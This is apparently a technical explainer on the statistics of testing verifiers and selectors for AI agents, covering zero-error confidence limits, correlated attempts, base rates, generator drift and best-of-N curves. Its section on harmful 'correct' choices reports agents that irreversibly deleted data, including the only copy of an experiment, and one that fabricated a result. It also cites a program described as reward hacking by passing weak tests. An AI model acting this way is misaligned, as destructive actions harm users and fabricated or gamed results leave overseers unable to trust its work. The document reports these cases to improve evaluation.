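A verifier that rejects all 20 wrong candidates in a test may still accept one in ten in use. A verifier with that false positive rate would pass the test about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The lowest error rate a tester can claim therefore depends on the number of cases, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

### When a test finds no errors

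Suppose a verifier has a true false positive rate F and judges n independent wrong candidates. The chance that it rejects all of them is (1 − F)ⁿ, which shrinks as F grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of F at which this chance has dropped to 5%. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the verifier makes no errors on 59 wrong candidates, the limit is 4.95%, which supports the claim "below 5%". If it makes none on 299, the limit is just under 1%, which supports "below 1%". For quick estimates, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of wrong candidates.

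If the verifier makes some errors, the upper limit is the highest rate at which that many errors or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves this general rule, the Clopper–Pearson limit. The table shows how many wrong candidates the rule requires.

| False positives found | Wrong candidates needed for "below 5%" | Wrong candidates needed for "below 1%" |
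|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone plans for 59 cases, finds one false positive, and then adds 34 more to reach the second row. A verifier with a true rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

Good verifiers also often fail the smallest test, which allows no errors in 59 cases. A verifier with a true false positive rate of 1% fails it 45% of the time, but fails only 13% of the time when the test allows two errors in 124 cases.

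*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems automatically, reports that its evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components. This gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. The paper adds that the evaluator may still produce false positives, and that the limit doesn't cover kinds of component outside the sample.

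### Which cases count

Only wrong candidates count towards n for a false positive rate, because a correct candidate can't become a false positive, and likewise only correct candidates count for a false negative rate. If 30% of a generator's candidates are correct, a test set of 299 has about 209 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts none of those, the result supports only a claim that the false positive rate is below 1.5%. Collecting 299 wrong candidates takes about 427 attempts, and the 128 or so correct candidates among them could at best support a claim that the false negative rate is below 2.4%.

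Wrong candidates are harder to collect from a strong generator. If 95% of its candidates are correct, the tester needs nearly 6,000 candidates to find 299 wrong ones. Planted failures are quicker to make, but they support a claim only about planted failures.

Published error rates often come from fewer relevant cases than the size of the test set suggests. The Universal Verifier's false positive rate of 1% came from 140 runs, but only the roughly 60 that had failed could produce a false positive. Even with no false positives, 60 failed runs would have supported only the claim that the rate was below 5%.

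A claim about a single failure mode also needs enough labelled cases of that failure. Poeltl and colleagues planted one violation for each of 109 criteria. That is enough to estimate an overall miss rate, but for any one criterion, detecting the single violation only gives an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate.

### Several attempts at the same task

The formula assumes that cases are independent. But testers often run an agent several times on each task, and a verifier that misjudges one attempt is likely to misjudge others at the same task.

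Wang and Qi had a language-model judge score 80 runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, four for each of 20 tasks. According to the benchmark's own checks, 42 runs failed. The judge accepted four of these, all attempts at the same task, and rejected eight successful runs, which were all the attempts at two other tasks.

Four errors in 42 runs give an upper limit of about 20% on the false positive rate. But the judge made the same error four times, and the 42 runs amount to about 11 tasks, so counting by task raises the limit to about 37%. By the same logic, Wang and Qi say that supporting a claimed false positive rate "below 5%" takes about 59 separate tasks on which the agent fails and the judge makes no errors.

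The judge's strength, measured by the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the benchmark's, was 0.70. Recalculating the correlation on 2,000 random draws of 20 tasks, with replacement and with all four runs of each task kept, gave a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.00. The interval reaches 1.00 because about 4% of such draws leave out all three tasks that the judge got wrong.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

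design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies this measure to repeated runs of agents and defines it as the share of total variance due to differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and if it is 1, the verifier is either right on every attempt at a task or wrong on every one. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. Kohli's formula for a panel of judges is the same calculation, with judges in place of attempts.

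*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated ρ for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers. A small Qwen model answered 24,998 problems eight times each, and the correlation between the checkers' errors on the same problem was 0.53. At that correlation, eight attempts at each of 100 tasks would have a design effect of 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so the 800 attempts would give about as much information as 170 independent ones. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, here a factor of about 2.2 (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

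More attempts at the same 100 tasks could never raise the effective number of cases above 100 / 0.53, or about 189. One attempt at each of 800 tasks would give 800 independent cases with the same number of labels. When labelling is the main expense, adding new tasks is therefore much better than repeating attempts at the same ones.

The 0.53 is only an example. In Xin's data, ρ was about zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, and it was higher for a larger model in a partial run. Some of the correlation may arise because certain problems are harder. Xin did not try to separate out that effect, but the cause of the correlation does not affect the width of an interval.

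Testers should estimate ρ from their own candidates, separately for correct and wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that pooling the two groups makes even a perfect judge's repeated verdicts on each item look highly correlated, because the judge accepts every correct item and rejects every wrong one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that putting the effective sample size into the zero-error formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends a model in which the error rate varies from task to task. But with no observed errors, the test data contain no information about how errors cluster. Resampling tasks doesn't help, because every resample also has no errors. A safe alternative is to count each task once. If a verifier rejected all 800 wrong candidates in a test, eight from each of 100 tasks,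 the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.4% if the candidates were treated as independent, 1.8% with an effective sample size of 170, and 3.0% if each task were counted once.

Tasks can be related too. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and a verifier that misreads one project's test output could err on many of that project's tasks. To claim that an error rate will hold for new projects, a tester needs many projects as well as many tasks.

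### When correct candidates are rarer

Precision also depends on base accuracy. Testers often build sets in which half the outputs are correct and half are wrong, because these measure both error rates efficiently. The precision measured on such a set applies only to a generator that is right half the time.

Suppose a verifier accepts 450 of 500 correct candidates and 50 of 500 wrong ones. Its precision on this test set, where half the candidates are correct, is 90%. If only 5% of the generator's candidates are correct, each correct case in the test set should count as 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 cases, and each wrong one as 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The 450 true positives then count as 45 and the 50 false positives as 95, so precision is 45 / 140, or 32%.

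*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, shows how large this effect is when a positive verdict means a defect. If 2% of citations were made up, about 16% of the best independent verifier's flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in 35 for one of the most aggressive tools. The tools' ranking on this measure is the same at any base rate because it depends on the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate.

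Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty. If the verifier had accepted only 5 of the 500 wrong candidates, its precision would be 99% on the balanced set and 83% for the weak generator. But the upper limit on its false positive rate would be 2.1%, and at that rate its precision for the weak generator would be 69%.

The tester also needs to know the new generator's base accuracy. Labelling a random sample of its candidates is the most direct way to find it. Without new labels, the tester can estimate it from the share of candidates a that the verifier accepts, using the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. In terms of the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F, it is

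base accuracy = (a − F) / (T − F)

A verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 that accepts 14% of candidates implies a base accuracy of (0.14 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 5%. If F is really 0.12, the base accuracy is 2.6% and precision is about 16% instead of 32%. The formula also assumes that T and F are the same for the new candidates as for the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction remains valid for shifted data when the judge's verdict depends only on whether the candidate is correct, but verdicts often depend on much else.

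### When the generator improves

The best evidence that a verifier's error rates change with the generator comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The study had 15 language models, from 2-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, answer questions and verify each other's answers without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

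At a false positive rate of 83%, the verifier can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by at most 1 / 0.83, or 1.2. If the generator were right half the time, at most 55% of accepted answers would be correct. A tester who had measured this verifier on the weaker model would have expected a much higher percentage.

The comparison covers only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems don't explain the change. The example may overstate the effect of the generator's strength alone, because the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and Lu and colleagues found that models are more lenient towards answers from their own family. But nearly all the verifiers rejected fewer wrong answers as generators became stronger, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

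Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves or getting simple arithmetic wrong, while stronger ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A language model that examined the wrong answers found fewer obvious errors in those from stronger generators. Two verifiers trained for long reasoning showed the same decline. All these models are now old, and they judged single answers, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The direction of the change is more likely to carry over, especially since the HumanEval tests also accepted a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models.

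False negatives depended more on problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as finding that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections contained such a mistake. A test set of mostly easy tasks would miss this weakness, which matters because a selector uses most of its extra attempts on hard tasks.

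*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that testers must measure a verifier's false positive rate on the generator's own errors. A verifier can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss those its generator tends to make.

Verifiers trained on labelled examples have a further problem because their training data come from older generators. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem, using answers from weaker, mostly older generators. Under all three training methods, every judge was less accurate on answers from stronger, newer generators. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, so outdated training data explains part of the loss. They also remained good at judging the older answers. Accuracy also fell on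 questions absent from the training data, so a test that reuses training questions will overstate a judge's accuracy on new ones.

### Which changes call for a new validation

Wang and Qi treat a verifier's measured strength as no longer valid once its model or settings change, because the judge in their company's platform ignored part of its instructions in some settings but not in others. Earlier text in the prompt can also change a verifier's error rate. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), verifiers flagged correct work less often after seeing an episode of auditing and repair than after seeing filler text of the same length, in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Fewer false alarms could mean better judgement or just greater reluctance to flag anything, so a tester also has to measure how often the verifier catches real errors.

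The amount of new work depends on what has changed.

| Change | What it can affect | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's model, prompt, settings or earlier context | Both error rates | Score the stored labelled candidates again |
| The acceptance threshold | Both error rates | Recalculate the rates from stored scores |
| The generator, its tools or its instructions | Mainly the false positive rate and base accuracy | Label new candidates from the changed generator |
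| New or harder kinds of task | Mainly the false negative rate and base accuracy | Label candidates for the new tasks |
| The mix of task types already tested | Overall averages | Reweight the rates for each type |

Changes to the verifier are relatively easy to test. Wang and Qi suggest labelling a balanced set of runs once and scoring it again after every change. That set can't show the effect of a new generator, because all its candidates come from the old one.

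### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

Some verifiers score a run after every step so that a developer can stop an agent that is likely to fail. Each check is another chance to flag a successful run by mistake. If a threshold wrongly flagged successful runs 5% of the time at each step, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64% of successful runs within 20 steps.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns any verifier's scores into a decision with a limit on this error over the whole run. Here too, a false alarm means flagging a successful run, which is a false negative.

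The method needs a calibration set of finished runs, each with the verifier's score after every step and a label for the final output. It divides them at random into two halves. With the first half, it trains a simple classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. It then calculates how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one:

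M = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π)

Here g is the predicted probability of success and π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded. If π is 0.6 and g has fallen to 0.3, M is 3.5, so the scores are 3.5 times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds.

The method uses the second half to set the threshold. For each successful run in that half, it records the highest value M reached. It then chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, and flags any new run as soon as its M goes above that threshold. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest value, the limit holds however many steps a run takes.

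The user chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a probability δ that the calibration set was unlucky and the true rate is higher. The method can meet these settings only if the second half has enough successful runs, n, that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

This is the zero-error calculation again. With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 successful runs, and the threshold is then the highest M that any of them reached. With fewer successful runs, the method never flags anything. Sadhuka and colleagues make α and δ add up to the desired overall rate and give nine-tenths of it to α. An overall rate of 5% then requires 116 successful runs in the second half, or about 460 labelled runs in total if the agent succeeds half the time.

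Well-calibrated scores alone don't provide this guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the rest at 0.5, where each score is exactly the probability of success. Rejecting every run that scores below 0.01 rejects about half of all successful runs, even though each rejected run had only a 0.5% chance of success.

In tests on six sets of mathematics and general questions, E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limit. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. A threshold of 0.4 on the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones. A raw-score threshold set by E-valuator's method flagged only 36% of failed runs and 12% of successful ones, so much of the benefit came from combining the scores into M. A 40% false alarm limit is too loose for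 many uses. Results varied more with only 100 labelled runs for calibration.

The guarantee requires the successful calibration runs to be independent draws from the same population as later successful runs, with the same agent, verifier and mix of tasks. Changing any of these can break the guarantee. Eight attempts at one task don't count as eight independent runs. The limit applies to the average false alarm rate across successful runs, so the rate on some tasks can be much higher. For example, the average is 5% if 90% of successful runs are on easy tasks with a 1% false alarm rate and 10% are on hard tasks with a 41% rate.

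E-valuator limits false alarms but does not guarantee that it will catch failures. A rule that never flags anything would also meet that limit. How many failed runs E-valuator catches depends on how informative the verifier's scores are. It also does not limit how often a selector's chosen output is wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can limit missed failures instead by swapping the roles of successful and failed runs. That is closer to what a selector needs, but precision would still depend on base accuracy.

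## Testing a selector by the outputs it chooses

A verifier that is good at judging single candidates isn't always good at choosing among several. Rahman and colleagues tested two Gemini models on both jobs. In failed SWE-bench runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro located the first mistake 26.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12.1%. But when each model chose one patch per issue from the same pool, Flash's choices solved 77.4% of the issues and 3.1 Pro's solved 75.8%. On Terminal-Bench, Flash was slightly better at locating mistakes and 3.1 Pro was better at choosing. Anyone who picked a selector by how well it located mistakes would have picked the worse one on both benchmarks, though the two tests used different runs and the smaller differences could be chance.

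A direct way to test a selector is to count how often it chooses a correct output. The tester collects a fixed pool of candidates for each task, labels each candidate correct or incorrect, and has every selector choose one per task. All the selectors choose from the same pool, so none can score higher because it was given better candidates.

### The share of the gap closed

A selector's result needs two reference points. One is a random pick, whose expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the pool. The other is pass@N, the result of a perfect choice. The share of the gap closed is

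share = (selected − random) / (pass@N − random)

The share is 1 for a perfect selector, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that favours wrong candidates.

The verifier from the table of 1,000 candidates accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose a selector uses it to choose among five candidates, each with a 30% chance of being correct. Because the verifier gives only a yes or no, the selector picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all five if none is accepted. Each candidate has a 34% chance of acceptance, so the verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87.5%, and the selector's pick is then correct 79.4% of the time. In the other 12.5% of cases, the pick is correct only 4.5% of the time. Overall, the selector is right about 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick and 83% for a perfect selector.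 It therefore achieves 0.40 / 0.53, or about 75%, of the possible gain over a random pick.

The share also depends on the number of candidates. This verifier closes 80% of the gap with two candidates but only 71% with a very large number, because pass@N approaches 100% while the verifier's accuracy levels off at 79%. Shares from different studies are therefore comparable only when the candidate pools are similar in size and difficulty.

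Published shares for agents are much lower than in this example. On Terminal-Bench, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports 83.1% for a random pick among five runs, 86.5% for the verifier's choices and 92.1% for a perfect choice. The verifier therefore achieved 38% of the possible gain over a random pick. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 25%.

Picking at random is a weak baseline, so the tester should also compare the selector with any simple rule that a developer could use instead. If the candidates come from several models, one such rule is to always take the best model's output. If the candidates are short answers, another is majority voting, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues found almost as good as a leading reward model. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that voting became considerably less accurate as the program that matches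 answers made more mistakes.

### Tasks that can't separate selectors, and ties that flatter them

If the candidates for a task are all correct or all wrong, every selector gets the same result. Selectors can only be compared on tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, and there may be few of these. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selectors on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five runs each. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, which left 36 tasks where the choice of run could affect the result.

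Their own verifier uses language models to work out what the task requires, run checks in a copy of the final environment, and review the evidence. A fixed rule then gives the run one of five verdicts, from verified to refuted.

| Selector | Tasks credited, all 89 | Tasks credited, 36 mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, written scores | 74 | 24 |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, token probabilities | about 78 | about 28 |
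| *Agent-as-a-Verifier* | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

A random pick from a mixed pool of five is right between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on how many of the five passed. The comparison has no row for a random pick, so 24 correct choices out of 36 could be well above chance or no better than chance. The lead of two tasks over the stronger version of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* is too small to mean much. Even the lead of six over the weaker version, which used the same underlying model, would be significant at the 5% level only if that version never chose correctly from a pool where the selector with 24 correct choices failed.

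The comparison's handling of ties also favours the new verifier. With only five verdicts, several runs often share the top rank, and Sun and colleagues credited a task if any of its top-ranked runs had passed. A verifier that gave every run the same verdict would therefore be credited with all 86 tasks, as many as a perfect selector. It would be fairer to credit each task with the fraction of its top-ranked runs that passed, which is the expected result of breaking the tie at random.

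Coarse scores make ties common. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that a judge giving whole-number scores tied on 27% of comparisons between Terminal-Bench runs. In one example, the same judge compared a correct run with a failed one 100 times on a scale of 1 to 5. It preferred the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. Random tie-breaking would average 56 correct choices, but the lenient rule, which counts ties as correct, would count all 100. Averaging all five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, removed the ties and produced 69 correct choices and 31 wrong ones, so the lenient rule would rank this better method below the single score.

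### Scout

Rahman and colleagues used the direct test to evaluate Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier they trained on step-by-step labels like those in TRAVERSE. They first trained Scout to imitate a larger model's explanations that agreed with the labels, then trained it further on its own outputs, with a reward for matching the labels. On failed runs, most of that reward was the share of correct steps it recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. This product is zero if Scout calls every step correct, whereas the average of the two shares would be one half.

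To choose among runs, Scout scores each one by its estimated probability that the run is correct. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs came from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). There were five runs for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and about three for each of 500 SWE-bench issues.

| Result | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
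| Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Rahman and colleagues describe selection as raising task success from 81.8% to 90.2% and from 75.6% to 78.0%. Those starting points are one agent's results, but the proper baseline is the average over the pool, which could be higher or lower. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt. Measured from that score, the gain is 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.4.

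Comparing the verifiers with each other avoids this problem because they all chose from the same runs. Scout beat the better of the two Gemini judges by about five tasks on Terminal-Bench and three issues on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench lead is impressive for such a small model, but the SWE-bench Verified lead could easily be chance.

Even the Terminal-Bench result may not carry over to new tasks. Most of the runs available for training Scout came from that benchmark, so Scout may have learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks. BixBench, a set of biological data analyses, is a cleaner test because Scout saw none of it in training. Using Scout to choose among 16 candidates raised success on BixBench from 50.1% to 53.2%. This is evidence that the skill transfers, but the gain is modest for sixteen times the work.

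### When a "correct" choice has done harm

A selection test is only as reliable as its labels. Rahman and colleagues also searched their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions and found 65, none of which the task required and three-quarters of which were irreversible. One language-model judge found that the agent had permanently destroyed something in 3 of the runs scored as solved, while another found 14 such runs. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another agent fabricated a result instead of computing it, and its run was also scored as solved.

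If the labels record only task success, choosing a destructive run that completes the task counts as a success. Two selectors could then get the same score even if one avoided destructive runs and the other preferred them. The tester can fix this by labeling harm separately and reporting how often each selector chooses a harmful run, alongside the rate for a random pick. At a rate of 14 in 2,518, a pool of candidates for 89 tasks might contain only two or three such runs, so the tester would have to add more.

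A verifier can also be penalised for a correct judgement if the label is wrong. One Terminal-Bench task is to write a faster program for a standard matrix calculation. Sun and colleagues' verifier found a matrix for which one program gave a wrong answer, and rejected the program even though it had earned full marks. The official correctness tests had used only one matrix of each size. A selector would get credit for choosing this program but not for avoiding it. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, but the error could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since the matrix contained both 0.5 and 10²³. In either case, the program broke the condition stated in the task.

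### Weakening a verifier on purpose

A developer deciding whether to improve a verifier needs to know how much better its choices would become. The developer can find out by adding errors to trusted verdicts in controlled amounts and seeing how the choices change. Wang and Qi did this with eight versions of an airline support agent that differed in their instructions. A version's score was its pass rate over 60 runs, two on each of 30 training tasks. They flipped each correct verdict with a fixed probability, picked the version with the highest resulting score, and measured its true pass rate on 20 other tasks. They repeated this 400 times for each error rate.

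The loss from errors, which they call regret, is the difference between that pass rate and that of the version chosen with correct verdicts. The last column below is calculated for a different task, choosing one of five outputs with a base accuracy of 30%.

| Verdicts flipped | Matthews correlation | Regret, choosing an agent version | Loss, choosing one output of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 points | 0 points |
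| 10% | 0.80 | −0.1 | 13 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.3 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 6.7 | 53 |

A verifier that is good enough for comparing agents may be far too weak for choosing among their outputs. With 20% of verdicts flipped, choosing an agent version lost about 4% of what a random choice would lose, while choosing a single output lost 47%. The losses differ because a version's score averages many verdicts, while a single output gets only one. If ε is the probability of a flip, a version with a true pass rate q has an expected score of ε + (1 − 2ε)q. Flipping 20% of verdicts therefore shrinks every expected difference between versions by 40% but leaves their order unchanged, and 60 runs are often enough to recover that order.

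Random flips are also less harmful than real errors, which often recur across attempts at the same task, as they did with Wang and Qi's language-model judge. Repeating the runs doesn't average out these recurring errors.

The regret figures are uncertain. Regret rose as the verifier weakened, but the 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.234 to 0.120, so the data are compatible with no effect. A version usually passed or failed all four runs of a task, so 20 tasks gave little more than 20 independent results. Each version's pass rate was therefore uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way. Wang and Qi estimate that they needed about 220 tasks. Eleven times as many tasks would narrow the interval by a factor of about 3.3, just enough to exclude zero if the slope stayed the same.

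The versions were also too similar in performance. The one that a perfect verifier would pick was only 6.9 points better than the average, so even a random choice would lose little on average. A second set of versions, for a retail agent, had no gap. The gap is worth checking before running such an experiment. In a test on single outputs, the equivalent is the difference between a random pick's score and pass@N. If that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the results, no selector can show an advantage over picking at random.

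In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) weakened a verifier more realistically. They had Qwen3-8B, a small model, write 512 programs for each of 28 hard programming problems, and recorded which wrong programs each available test rejected. They then chose small sets of tests that together rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs, and added a verifier that accepted everything. They tried to avoid tests that would reject correct programs, so nearly all the remaining errors were false positives. One or two tests per problem were usually enough to reject three-quarters of the wrong programs.

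In rejection sampling, eliminating a verifier's last few false positives raises accuracy much more than eliminating the first few. If base accuracy is 30% and the verifier accepts every correct program, the formula for rejection sampling shows that the chosen program is correct 30% of the time when the verifier rejects no wrong programs, 36% when it rejects a quarter of them, 46% when it rejects half and 63% when it rejects three-quarters. Reaching 98% requires rejecting 99% of wrong programs.

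In the experiments, filtering the model's programs, voting among those that passed, and revising the model's instructions from test results all worked less well as the verifier weakened. Yoshiyama and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a verifier for the problem. The model invents related problems with known answers and trains on them before attempting the real one. With no usable verifier, this training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. It hardly helped on problems the model originally solved at most 10% of the time. Plain sampling with a strong verifier did slightly better on those problems, because it could still find the rare correct program.

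The same study shows when majority voting fails. To vote on programs, Yoshiyama and colleagues ran them all on the same inputs and favoured the one whose outputs agreed most with the others. This works when correct programs form the largest group with matching outputs, which was true for only 10 of the 28 problems. Where they formed the second-largest group, voting did much worse. Generating more candidates can't fix this, because it only makes the lead of the largest, incorrect group clearer.

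### What a trustworthy best-of-N curve costs

Developers often choose N, the number of candidate answers per question, from a curve of best-of-N accuracy against N. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated that drawing this curve up to N = 64 for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, takes 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all. The first answer to each question gives the point for N = 1, the higher-scoring of the first two gives the point for N = 2, and so on.

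Each point on the curve is right on average, but any of them can be several percentage points too high or too low. Suppose true accuracy stops improving after N = 10. The measured curve will still have a highest point, perhaps at N = 37, and the developer will choose it partly because its estimate is high by chance. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy if N was fixed in advance, but not if N was chosen because it looked best, since that choice favours estimates that are too high.

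A simultaneous band solves this problem. It is a set of intervals, one for each N, with a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve, so it holds at whichever N the developer picks. If the band does contain the curve, any N whose upper limit is below another N's lower limit can't be the best, and picking the N with the highest lower limit loses at most the full width of the band compared with the true best.

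Sarkar and Baichoo set the band at 1/32 either way, about 3 percentage points. With a standard method, this takes 192,000 answers, or 3,000 sets of 64. Much of that total is needed to cover every N at once. By the usual approximation, about 1,000 sets would be enough for one N fixed in advance. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among 64 values of N raises that to about 2,900.

The standard method also includes uncertainty from which questions are drawn, which a fixed benchmark doesn't have. Suppose the selector is right 95% of the time on one question and 5% on another. If the tester picks one of the two at random, the result has a variance of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. If the tester always asks both, only the variation within each question matters, and that is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. In Sarkar and Baichoo's data, about three-quarters of the variance at N = 64 came from differences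 between questions.

Their method draws two new sets of answers to every question in each round. The disagreement between the two sets shows how much the result varies within questions, and the test stops once the band is narrow enough. The method certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers, 59% fewer than the standard method needed but twelve times as many as it takes to draw the curve.

The bootstrap, which resamples the answers already collected, is a less demanding alternative. Sarkar and Baichoo reject it because its 95% bands missed part of the true curve in 58 of 925 trials, or 6.3%, which is only slightly more than the 5% allowed for such bands. The bootstrap has no guarantee, but on this evidence it would be good enough for many everyday decisions. Sarkar and Baichoo's own bands never missed in 3,255 trials, so those bands may be wider than necessary.

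Drawing the curve takes far fewer labels than answers, because only the answers the selector chooses need labels. The choice changes only when a new answer outscores all earlier ones, which the kth answer does with probability 1/k if scores don't tie. A set of 64 answers therefore needs about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64, or 4.7, labels on average. For 100 such sets, that is about 470 labels instead of 6,400, which matters for agents because their outputs may need expert review.

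The certificate applies only to the questions on the list. An estimate for new questions is also uncertain because questions vary. If three-quarters of a total variance of 0.25 lies between questions, a sample of 100 questions leaves an uncertainty of about 8.5 points either way, however many answers the tester generates for each. As with error rates, extra budget is better used on more tasks than on more answers per task. Large values of N are rarely worth certifying, since half of the 185 curves that Sarkar and Baichoo studied came within 1/32 of their best by N = 10.

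### Why the winner looks better than it is

The highest of several measured scores also overstates the quality of the winner. Suppose eight versions of an agent all have a true pass rate of 50%, and a developer tests each on 20 separate tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the eight is on average 1.4 standard errors too high. The winner will appear to pass about 66% of tasks, although it is no better than the others. With 200 tasks each, the overstatement shrinks to about 5 points.

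Wang and Qi looked for this effect, known as the winner's curse, in their airline experiment. Even with correct verdicts, the chosen version's pass rate was 20 points higher on the training tasks than on the held-out ones. They attribute 9 of those points to a difference between the two sets of tasks that affected every version, and 11 to choosing the top scorer. None of these figures was statistically significant, and the overstatement didn't appear in the retail experiment, so the figures are better taken as an illustration of the effect than as an estimate of its size.

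The verifier's score for a single chosen output has a similar problem. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, a verifier that assigned 79% confidence to every candidate it accepted would be perfectly calibrated on individual candidates, but only 62% of the selector's final outputs would be correct.

One way to reduce this error is to give the verifier the whole pool. Kim and colleagues trained a small verifier that scores each mathematics answer using all the others, including how many agree with it. If the answers to a question are scattered, the question is probably hard and even the best candidate should get a low score. With 64 answers per question, choosing this way improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives, and the winner's score remained a good estimate of its chance of being right. The answers came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the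 results may not extend to agents. Testers also can't evaluate such a verifier on isolated candidates, because each candidate's score depends on the rest of the pool.

The most dependable remedy is to hold some tasks out of every decision about the selector. The developer uses the other tasks to choose the verifier, the threshold and N, then runs the finished selector once on the held-out tasks and reports that result. If the developer then changes the selector, they need new tasks to measure it again.
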